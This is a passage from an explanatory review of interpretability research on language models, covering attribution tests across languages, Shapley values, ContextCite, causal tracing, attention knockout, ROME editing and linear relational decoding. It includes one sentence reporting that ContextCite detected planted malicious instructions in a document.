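The largest gap between attention's win rates with deletion and with infill is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. The win rate for gradients was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill, so attention looks slightly better than gradients with deletion but far worse with infill. This case is exceptional. Across the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave attention a higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases, by a median of 1.7 points. The mean difference was 4.6 points, and would be 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 result on e-SNLI.

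On IMDB, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review does more damage than replacing it. However, the passages borrowed for infill may express an opinion that competes with the chosen words. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. That is sensible, but both operators discard 80% of the text, so they can agree and still share a bias. Rewording the prompt's instructions also changed the result, moving GPT-2's win rate for attention on SST-2 between 43% and 73%, a wider range than almost any gap between the operators.

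Basu and Chakraborty also report that attributions did worse than random in 18 of the 56 English tests with deletion. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients, which often selected the first function word. For example, in "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1's gradients selected "a", which did worse than every random set. But "worse than random" here means any win rate below 50%. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, a difference from chance about as small as the published margins of error for such values, and only two were below 40%.

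Ties also count against the attribution. If a text has five tokens and the test keeps one, a random choice will match the attribution's choice, and so tie with it, a fifth of the time. An attribution no better than chance would then win only 40% of comparisons under deletion. On very short texts, a win rate slightly below 50% is therefore weak evidence for or against the attribution.

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's win rate with its plausibility, measured by overlap with the words people had marked as evidence. The correlations for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral were all below 0.04 in absolute value. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, but the finding is narrower than the others because it covers only one task and three models. In a separate check with three prompts, GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI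 examples right, about the same as guessing among three answers, so there was little reason to expect it to rely on the evidence people marked.

### Results in six other languages

Basu and Chakraborty ran the same test on texts in six other languages, where the models had to judge whether each text's opinion was positive or negative. The table again gives the win rates for attention, first with deletion and then with infill. A dash means the model produced no valid output.

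| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 | 57.5 / 50.0 | 29.7 / 43.2 | 62.4 / 71.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 59.6 / 65.1 | 48.6 / 51.6 | 62.3 / 66.1 | 52.7 / 58.3 | 73.7 / 65.6 | 69.0 / 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9 / 39.7 | 49.0 / 46.2 | 53.7 / 52.3 | 58.3 / 52.9 | 59.2 / 54.8 | 37.1 / 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 | 49.1 / 37.3 | 73.0 / 70.3 | 63.4 / 44.8 |
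| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 | 60.6 / 56.2 | 79.3 / 81.6 | 57.0 / 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 / 51.0 | 65.6 / 55.5 | 53.1 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 50.0 | 57.2 / 53.1 | 72.6 / 62.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / – | 56.1 / – | 49.0 / 50.7 | – / 80.0 |

No model did well in every language. Llama 3.1 had the best results in French and the worst in Hindi. In German, only Qwen was clearly above chance with both operators, unless Mistral's 55.5% with infill also counts as clearly above chance. In Turkish, attention worked well for Qwen, LFM2 and Llama 3.1 but did worse than random for GPT-2. Results also depended on the attribution method. With deletion, Mistral's attention won 72.6% of comparisons in Arabic, while its gradients won 39.9%.

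Splitting words into many tokens does not explain the differences. GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English and 1.8 times as many for French, yet its win rate was far higher in Hindi. Basu and Chakraborty speculate that German compound words and flexible word order, and Turkish suffixes, play a role, but they did not test this. The kind of text also varied, from customer feedback on social media in German to tweets in Arabic, so a difference between two columns may have little to do with the languages.

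The most extreme result, GPT-2's win rate of 15.8% in French, is also doubtful. When Basu and Chakraborty varied how many words to keep, the win rate at the same setting of 20% was 49.0%. The first result's confidence interval of 11% to 20% seems to rule out chance, but it evidently leaves out some source of variation between runs.

### Words that stand in for each other

Erasing one word at a time can miss words that matter. In the invented example, the probability starts at 0.95. Deleting "superb" lowers it by 0.05 and deleting "moving" lowers it by 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.40. The two separate effects add up to 0.07, less than a fifth of the joint effect.

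The opposite error occurs when words have an effect only in combination. If an answer requires two facts from a text, deleting either one removes the whole effect. Leave-one-out then assigns the full effect to each fact, and the scores add up to twice the actual effect.

*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, an online research note, describes an experiment on GPT-4's written working for maths problems it had solved. The experiment changed one number in the working by at most 3 and had the model redo everything after it. In 68% of cases, the error did not carry through to the answer. The model may have relied on several earlier numbers at once, or it may have corrected the altered number as if it were a typing mistake.

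Shapley values, which the note uses to score the numbers, address the first possibility. They average a word's effect over all the sets of other words that could be present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of *n* words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in *S* are present. If we always keep "A" and "film", adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.38 when "moving" is absent (0.55 to 0.93) and by 0.05 when it is present. The Shapley value of "superb" is the average of these, 0.215. For "moving" it is 0.185, and the two values add up to 0.40, the full increase from adding both words. If a model takes a majority vote of three equal numbers, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output, but the Shapley value still gives each a third of the credit.

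The number of sets doubles with every additional word, so 20 words require about a million runs. Random sampling reduces the number of runs but adds noise. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, did about as badly as random scores on the fine-tuned model. Shapley values also have the out-of-distribution problem, because most of the sets leave out many words. The research note replaced missing digits with underscores, which it says may have made the model behave unusually.

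### Fitting a surrogate to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the cost by scoring sentences instead of words and assuming that only a few of them matter. For a response that a model has written from some documents, ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, each sentence having a 50% chance of removal. It then measures the probability *p* of the same response and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. Finally, it fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts these values from which sentences were present:

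$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{k}\big(g_k - w \cdot v_k - b\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $g_k$ is the converted probability in run *k*, and $v_k$ has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted. The weights *w* are the sentences' scores. The last term sets most weights to zero, so a few runs can be enough. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs covered a context of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs, and exact Shapley values about 3 × 10²⁹.

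Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the response's probability fell after deleting the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradient size. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. They also planted malicious instructions in a document. When these changed the response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

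Testing how well a method predicts the effects of new deletions favors methods that learn from deletions, as it favored LIME. But deleting whole sentences leaves the others readable, so these tests probably produce fewer odd inputs than tests that delete single words.

A surrogate that only adds up weights can't represent redundancy between words or sentences. An ordinary least-squares fit to the probabilities for the four versions of the film review gives "superb" a weight of 0.215 and "moving" 0.185, the same as their Shapley values. It correctly predicts a drop of 0.40 from deleting both words, but it also predicts a drop of 0.215 from deleting "superb" alone, when the actual drop is 0.05. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response and their effects roughly added up, so the surrogate fitted well. If both sentences had stated the same fact, their scores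 wouldn't have shown that either one was enough.

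## Tracing how a model recalls a fact

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model such as GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". Erasing words can show that the prediction depends on "Space Needle". But the answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, and erasing words can't show where in the model this happens. Researchers have tried to locate it with two interventions on internal states. Causal tracing damages the subject of the prompt, then looks for states that bring the answer back when restored. Attention knockout prevents the last position from attending to chosen words at chosen layers.

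### Damaging the subject and restoring one state

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The corrupted run keeps the original prompt but adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of token vectors, so it removes most of the information about which landmark the prompt names but leaves "is in downtown" intact. In a trace of a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

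The patch restores one clean vector at a time. The indirect effect of the vector at token position *i* after layer $\ell$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The total effect, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. Repeating the patch at every position and layer shows where clean information is enough to restore the answer.

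Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the output of a single feedforward block or attention layer had almost no effect, so for these components they restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Average indirect effect |
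|---|---|---|
| One whole vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten feedforward blocks | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention layers, last subject token only | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention layers, any position | Last position, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

The effects cluster at two sites. The late site, at the last position in the upper layers, is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name ("le" in this case). Restoring a single vector there recovered nearly half of what the noise had removed.

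To check the role of the feedforward blocks, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token while holding the later feedforward blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers still did. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not have this effect. They concluded that the middle feedforward blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorised facts about the subject, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy those facts to the last position.

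Some prompts differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the states that restored the answer "Microsoft" were at "Windows", and the model's recall of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered did not depend on the token "Electric". The last subject token may therefore matter because it is usually the first position with access to the whole name. When an earlier word is enough to identify the subject, recall can start there.

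### Blocking the last position from reading the subject

Causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore the answer, but it doesn't show by which route, or at which layers, their information reaches the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the route with attention knockout. An attention head computes its weight from position *r* to position *c* as

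$$a_{r,c} = \frac{\exp(s_{r,c} + M_{r,c})}{\sum_{j \le r} \exp(s_{r,j} + M_{r,j})}$$

where *s* is the raw attention score and *M* is normally zero. Setting $M_{r,c}$ to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, which is also how the causal mask hides later tokens. The other weights grow so that they still sum to one. If a head gives 0.5 to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.2 to the rest, blocking the subject raises the other two to 0.71 and 0.29. The intervention therefore changes what the head takes from the other words too.

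Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 ordinary prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, which express the relation. They blocked windows of neighbouring layers, 9 out of 48 in GPT-2 XL and 5 out of 28 in GPT-J, because other layers nearby might carry the same information if only one were blocked.

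Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. When Geva and colleagues left only one subject token readable, the model usually kept its prediction if that token was the last one, but otherwise the prediction usually lost 50% to 100% of its probability. Causal tracing also found that the last subject token is important, and Geva and colleagues' intervention confirms this without adding noise.

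Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to recalling facts, because the subject often comes first in the prompt, and blocking the first position hurts GPT models whatever word is there. When the first position was left readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. The effects of blocking the subject and the relation still peaked at different layers.

A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. By the middle layers, "owned" may already contain information about Beats Music from earlier layers, and the last position can get this information from "owned" even when its direct access to the subject is blocked. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, but note that a connection is still critical if removing it causes a large drop.

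### Enrichment, movement and extraction

Geva and colleagues inferred from these and further experiments that recall happens in three steps. First, early layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many facts about the subject. Information about the relation then moves from the other words to the last position. Finally, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the relevant fact from the enriched vector.

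The evidence for enrichment comes from multiplying the subject's vector by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list for "Iron Man" includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's original token vectors. Removing the output of ten early feedforward blocks at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%, while removing ten attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

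These figures concern related words that a researcher can read from the vector, but the model may not use those words. Reading earlier layers with the output matrix is also only approximate. To test whether the answer depends on enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the enriched subject vectors that the attention layers receive with subject vectors from early layers, and successful extractions fell by up to half.

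They counted an extraction whenever the vector that an attention layer added to the last position would by itself have ranked the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2 XL this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feedforward blocks. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked the last position from reading the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked it from reading the other words. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was only about 1,000, so the attention heads must have selected it or contributed it themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions, at least one head's weights linked a subject token directly to the answer, for instance "iPod" to "Apple". Some of the knowledge may therefore be stored in the attention heads, which Meng and colleagues had described as copying it.

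Almost a third of the prompts showed no extraction by an attention layer. Attention may still have mattered there, because several layers could each raise the answer's score a little without any of them ranking it first. The account therefore describes a common pattern in these two models but doesn't explain how they produced many of their correct answers. Other researchers have since approximated the step from subject to answer with a linear map.

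### How the choice of corruption changes the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They built 145 such pairs and restored the feedforward blocks at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

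Meng and colleagues had reported that their map was robust to the choice of noise, but they tried only other kinds of noise. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal operation, and found some evidence for this in another task. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads copy the right name at the last position, and on ordinary prompts they give that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right name, and the heads attend to it, so they still work as before. Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

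They recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because it gives the model ordinary text. However, patching between two landmarks traces only the information that distinguishes them, while noise also removes what they share. The difference in peak height may therefore come partly from replacement tracing less information and partly from noise disrupting the model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, since replacement did so for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

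### Probabilities, logits and windows

The measure of success also affects where recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda summed, across all layers, the effects of restoring feedforward blocks at the last subject token, then divided by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
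| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured in probability, the last subject token clearly dominates. Measured in logit difference, it is only slightly ahead with replacement, and behind with noise.

The softmax explains how this can happen. If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 2%, a patch that raises the answer's logit by 1 brings the probability to about 5%, while a patch that raises the logit by 3 brings it to about 29%. The second patch has three times the effect in logits but about eight times the effect in probability, so a map of probabilities makes strong sites look more dominant than a map of logits does. Probability can also hide components that work against the answer, because it can't fall below zero. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, even a very harmful component can lower it by only 3 points. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer the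 logit difference.

Restoring several layers together sharpens the map further. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak from restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects from restoring its layers one at a time. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed one for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring the feedforward blocks one at a time produced only a weak peak at layer 15. A window might have a larger effect because its layers together perform a computation that none can do alone, or because restoring all of them keeps corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, the effect of a window can't be attributed to any one layer within it.

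The results of attention knockout also depend on the size of the window, the number of layers blocked at once. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words in a single layer did not significantly change the answer. The two peaks appeared with every larger window Geva and colleagues tried, from 5 to 21 layers. This is better evidence than a result at one chosen window size.

### Editing the fact somewhere else

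Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the model's weights. If the middle feedforward blocks store facts, then rewriting one of these blocks should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in the block as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the block's internal vector at the last subject token, averaged over several texts. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris", which ROME finds by optimisation. It then changes the matrix to

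$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where *C* describes the keys that normally occur and $\Lambda$ is set so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. This stores the new fact while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Successful edits seemed to confirm the location, but Meng and colleagues had compared editing and tracing only on average. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one with windows of five layers, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers in turn. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

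$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

A layer's tracing effect for a fact was a poor guide to how well editing that layer would change the fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that the standard methods edit, but those methods still worked.

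The edits were so successful that there was little variation to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But this can't fully explain why the tracing effect added so little to the prediction. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite a noised subject. That task closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

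In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing addresses a different question from editing, and they do not conclude that it is wrong. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle feedforward block could store any fact, which fits the finding that edits succeed at many layers.

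This reply defends the trace, but if editing works almost equally well where tracing shows little effect, a successful edit is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing may still help in choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other positions. Hase and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested this for individual facts.

### Other model families

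Later studies have repeated these experiments on other models, with mixed results. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced three multilingual models, measuring effects in logits because probability overstated some tokens. The early feedforward site appeared in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even on English prompts. In all three models, attention knockout showed that subject information reached the last position in later layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, information from the other words peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones, so it did not strictly arrive before the subject information.

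*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, each on 100 facts that it completed correctly. The main comparison covers GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-2 and Llama showed the early feedforward site. In both Qwen models, restoring the early attention layers at the last subject token had the larger effect. Meng and colleagues had seen a weaker form of this in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and suggested that models with fewer layers must process the subject's name more quickly. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers and the Qwen models have 28.

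A second test gave a different result for Qwen. Starting from a restored state, Choe and colleagues put the early attention layers back to their corrupted outputs. The recovered probability barely changed, although much of it should have disappeared if those layers were essential. They concluded that the test had failed to suppress the attention layers, so they ran another, in which they set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. The results again pointed to attention. But a prediction can be related to the Space Needle without being "Seattle", and zeroed outputs may be as unlike the model's normal activations as noise is. The first two results can also both be right if the model has a backup route to the same information.

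Choe and colleagues also traced with noise and probability, so their maps may exaggerate some sites for the reasons that Zhang and Nanda give. Repeating the traces with replaced subjects and logit differences would show how much of the contrast between Qwen and the other models remains. For now, the late transfer of subject information to the last position has the broadest support, since it appeared in all five models tested in the two attention knockout studies. The claim that early feedforward blocks supply the facts is less general, so anyone who relies on it to edit or audit a model would have to test it on that model first.

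## Treating a relation as a linear map

Researchers use causal tracing and attention knockout to find where a model recalls a fact. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked what the model computes to recall it. They propose that many relations can each be described by one matrix and one constant vector. For "plays the instrument", multiplying the model's representation of a musician by the matrix and adding the vector would give its representation of the musician's instrument. These two operations would replace many layers of attention heads and feedforward blocks, including the heads that carry subject information to the last position.

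### Estimating the map

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the vector at "Davis" after one of the earlier or middle layers. Let *o* be the vector at the last position after the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything in between is a complicated function *F*, and the claim is that

$$o = F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix *W* comes from the model's own derivatives. For an example subject $s_i$, the Jacobian $J_i$ is a table of slopes, one for each pairing of a number in *s* with a number in *o*. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight examples of the relation:

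$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

If *F* were exactly linear, every example would give the same slopes and $\beta$ would be 1. In GPT-J, however, the averaged slopes were too shallow. For the four relations Hernandez and colleagues report, moving from one subject to another changed the output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as *W* predicted. They therefore set $\beta$ to 2.25 for all relations in that model. On average, the map's answer matched the model's 59% of the time with this setting and 43% with $\beta$ = 1. It matched 17% of the time with $\beta$ = 0, which leaves only the constant and so gives the same answer for every subject.

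For a small invented example, suppose that each vector has two numbers and that those in *o* are the logits of "trumpet" and "guitar". Let $\beta$ = 1 and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the matrix could be the average of slopes of 1.8 and 2.2 at two examples. If Miles Davis is at (3, 1), the map gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for "trumpet", where the 1 is the constant, and 3 + 1 = 4 for "guitar", so it predicts "trumpet". If Cat Stevens is at (1, 5), it gives 3 and 6, so it predicts "guitar". A third musician at (2, 2) gets 5 and 4. The matrix alone would give 4 for both, and the constant adds 1 to "trumpet". If the model outputs "guitar" for this musician, the map's prediction is wrong.

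### Matching the answer and changing it

Hernandez and colleagues apply the map to new subjects and count how often its top token matches the model's. They call this rate faithfulness, but "match rate" is a safer name. The rate is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a map can give the same answers as the model without resembling the process that produced them.

Their other test, which they call causality, runs the map backwards to find an edit that should change the answer:

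$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers set *o'* to the model's output vector for Cat Stevens. In the invented example, *o'* − *o* is (3, 6) − (7, 4) = (−4, 2), and multiplying this by the inverse of *W* gives (−2, 4). Adding that to the vector for Miles Davis, (3, 1), gives (1, 5), the vector for Cat Stevens. The researchers patch the edited vector in at "Davis", and the edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

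Hernandez and colleagues' derivation divides the edit by $\beta$, but they left this step out because larger edits worked better. Their edits to GPT-J were therefore 2.25 times as large as the fitted map implies, so a successful edit is stronger evidence for its direction than for its size. They also checked that they weren't simply writing the answer into the subject's position. In the relations they plotted, the edit's success closely followed the success of copying in the other subject's whole vector, while inserting *o'* itself gave different results.

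### Which relations fit

They tested 47 relations, including facts, common knowledge, word forms and stereotypes, on subjects for which the model answered correctly. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Match rate | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
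| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The match rate exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The clearest failure was on chief executives. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried, including a regression fitted to the same number of examples, had a match rate above 6%. The model must have recalled these names in some other way.

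Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer can't linearly encode so many possible names. But the number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because the map did much better on 76 past tenses than on six instruments.

In almost every relation, edits succeeded more often (81% on average) than the map matched the answer (59%). Editing is easier in one respect, because it starts from an output vector that already contains the new answer, and the rest of the model still runs normally afterwards. For chief executives, edits can therefore succeed 31% of the time even though the map almost never finds the right name. The two rates had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, but Hernandez and colleagues had chosen $\beta$ to make the tests agree as well as possible. With $\beta$ = 1, the correlation was 0.58.

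### Word forms

Comparatives and past tenses, which scored high, may not need the constant at all. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the map with and without the constant on a set of word pairs in GPT-J. On 14 relations between word forms, such as "child" and "children", the matrix alone had a match rate of 90%, and the full map had 95%. On other relations, such as an animal and its young, the rates were 40% and 61%.

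Part of the success on word forms may come from copying. Both studies compare only the first token of the answer, and a model may produce "seriousness" as two tokens, "serious" and "ness". A map that only reproduced the subject would then count as a match. Among the matrix's top predictions for "-ness" nouns at one layer, Xia and Kalita found 7 complete nouns and 35 bare stems. For plurals they found 42 correct forms, including irregular ones such as "women", and no stems. The evidence for a linear map is therefore much stronger for plurals.

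Xia and Kalita also tested plurals in eight other languages with Llama 7B. Averaged over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone had a match rate of 56%, and the full map 68%. For the typical colour of an object, the rates were 19% and 70%. So the matrix again accounted for more of the full map's match rate on word forms, although the constant mattered more than it had in English. The prompts followed fixed templates, so it is unclear how well such a map would work on reordered sentences. They did not test edits in any language.

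### A learned probe and other wordings

The derivatives take a long time to compute and describe the model only near the chosen examples. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a probe instead, which is a small model that predicts something from another model's internal vectors. Given the vector for a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", their probe had to reproduce the probabilities that the language model assigns to "past", "present" and "future" when someone asks for the tense. It computes

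$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot s + b_{y'})}$$

where *y* is one of the permitted answers, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are learned. The vector *s* comes from the sentence alone, without the question, so the probe can succeed only if the sentence's vector already contains the information.

Valer and colleagues tested four properties of sentences: language, tense, truth and whether they express an opinion. They measured agreement with the model's top answer by F1 score. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.98 for language, 0.88 for opinion and at least 0.90 for tense and truth. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it did about as well on tense and truth but scored only 0.62 for language and 0.50 for opinion. The derivative-based map came close to the probe only on truth. But it needed different prompts, and in two cases these biased the model towards particular answers,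 such as "Arabic" and "Swahili", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing derivatives with training.

A probe trained on thousands of sentences can also find a pattern that the model never uses. Valer and colleagues controlled for chance by training the same probe on shuffled vectors, but they didn't test whether editing the vectors changed the model's answer. Their results show that the information is linearly available, a weaker claim than Hernandez and colleagues made. The questions had only 2 to 20 possible answers, so they don't test the kind of relation on which the original map failed.

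Rewording a relation made little difference to the original method's results. In GPT-J, "works as a" and "By profession, … is a" gave match rates of 44% and 46%, and for each of the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues reworded, the results differed by at most 5 points. Valer and colleagues found larger effects. On Gemma, asking about a sentence's language in Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's F1 score by an average of 12.5 points compared with English and Chinese. On Llama, only Italian lowered it, by 6.7 points. Asking about truth with "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" instead of "True/False" hardly affected Llama's results but changed Gemma's substantially, especially in early layers.

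In both studies, the researchers fitted a new map or probe for each wording, so the results show how linear a relation remains when reworded, not whether one map works for every wording. A probe's score can also change because the model answers the new question differently.

### Predicting which relations are linear

The map may succeed because the subject's vector already contains the answer, whether or not the model uses it. Hernandez and colleagues found signs of this when they gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top prediction was the true answer on only 2% of these prompts, but the map recovered the true answer from the subject's vector 54% of the time. A map that gives "London" when the model outputs "Oslo" reveals something the model has represented, but it doesn't explain the model's output.

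Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried to predict the match rate from the subject alone. Their "entity lens" takes its slopes from the neutral prompt "… is known for", filled in with other entities of the same type:

$$\mathrm{lens}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

They then converted the result into a ranking of all tokens and recorded the rank of the model's answer to the relation's question. The lens had no access to the relation or its answers, but its score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the match rate across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues infer that a relation tends to be linear if its answer is among the things the subject brings to mind. For example, a country readily brings its capital to mind, but few people's names bring their fathers to mind.

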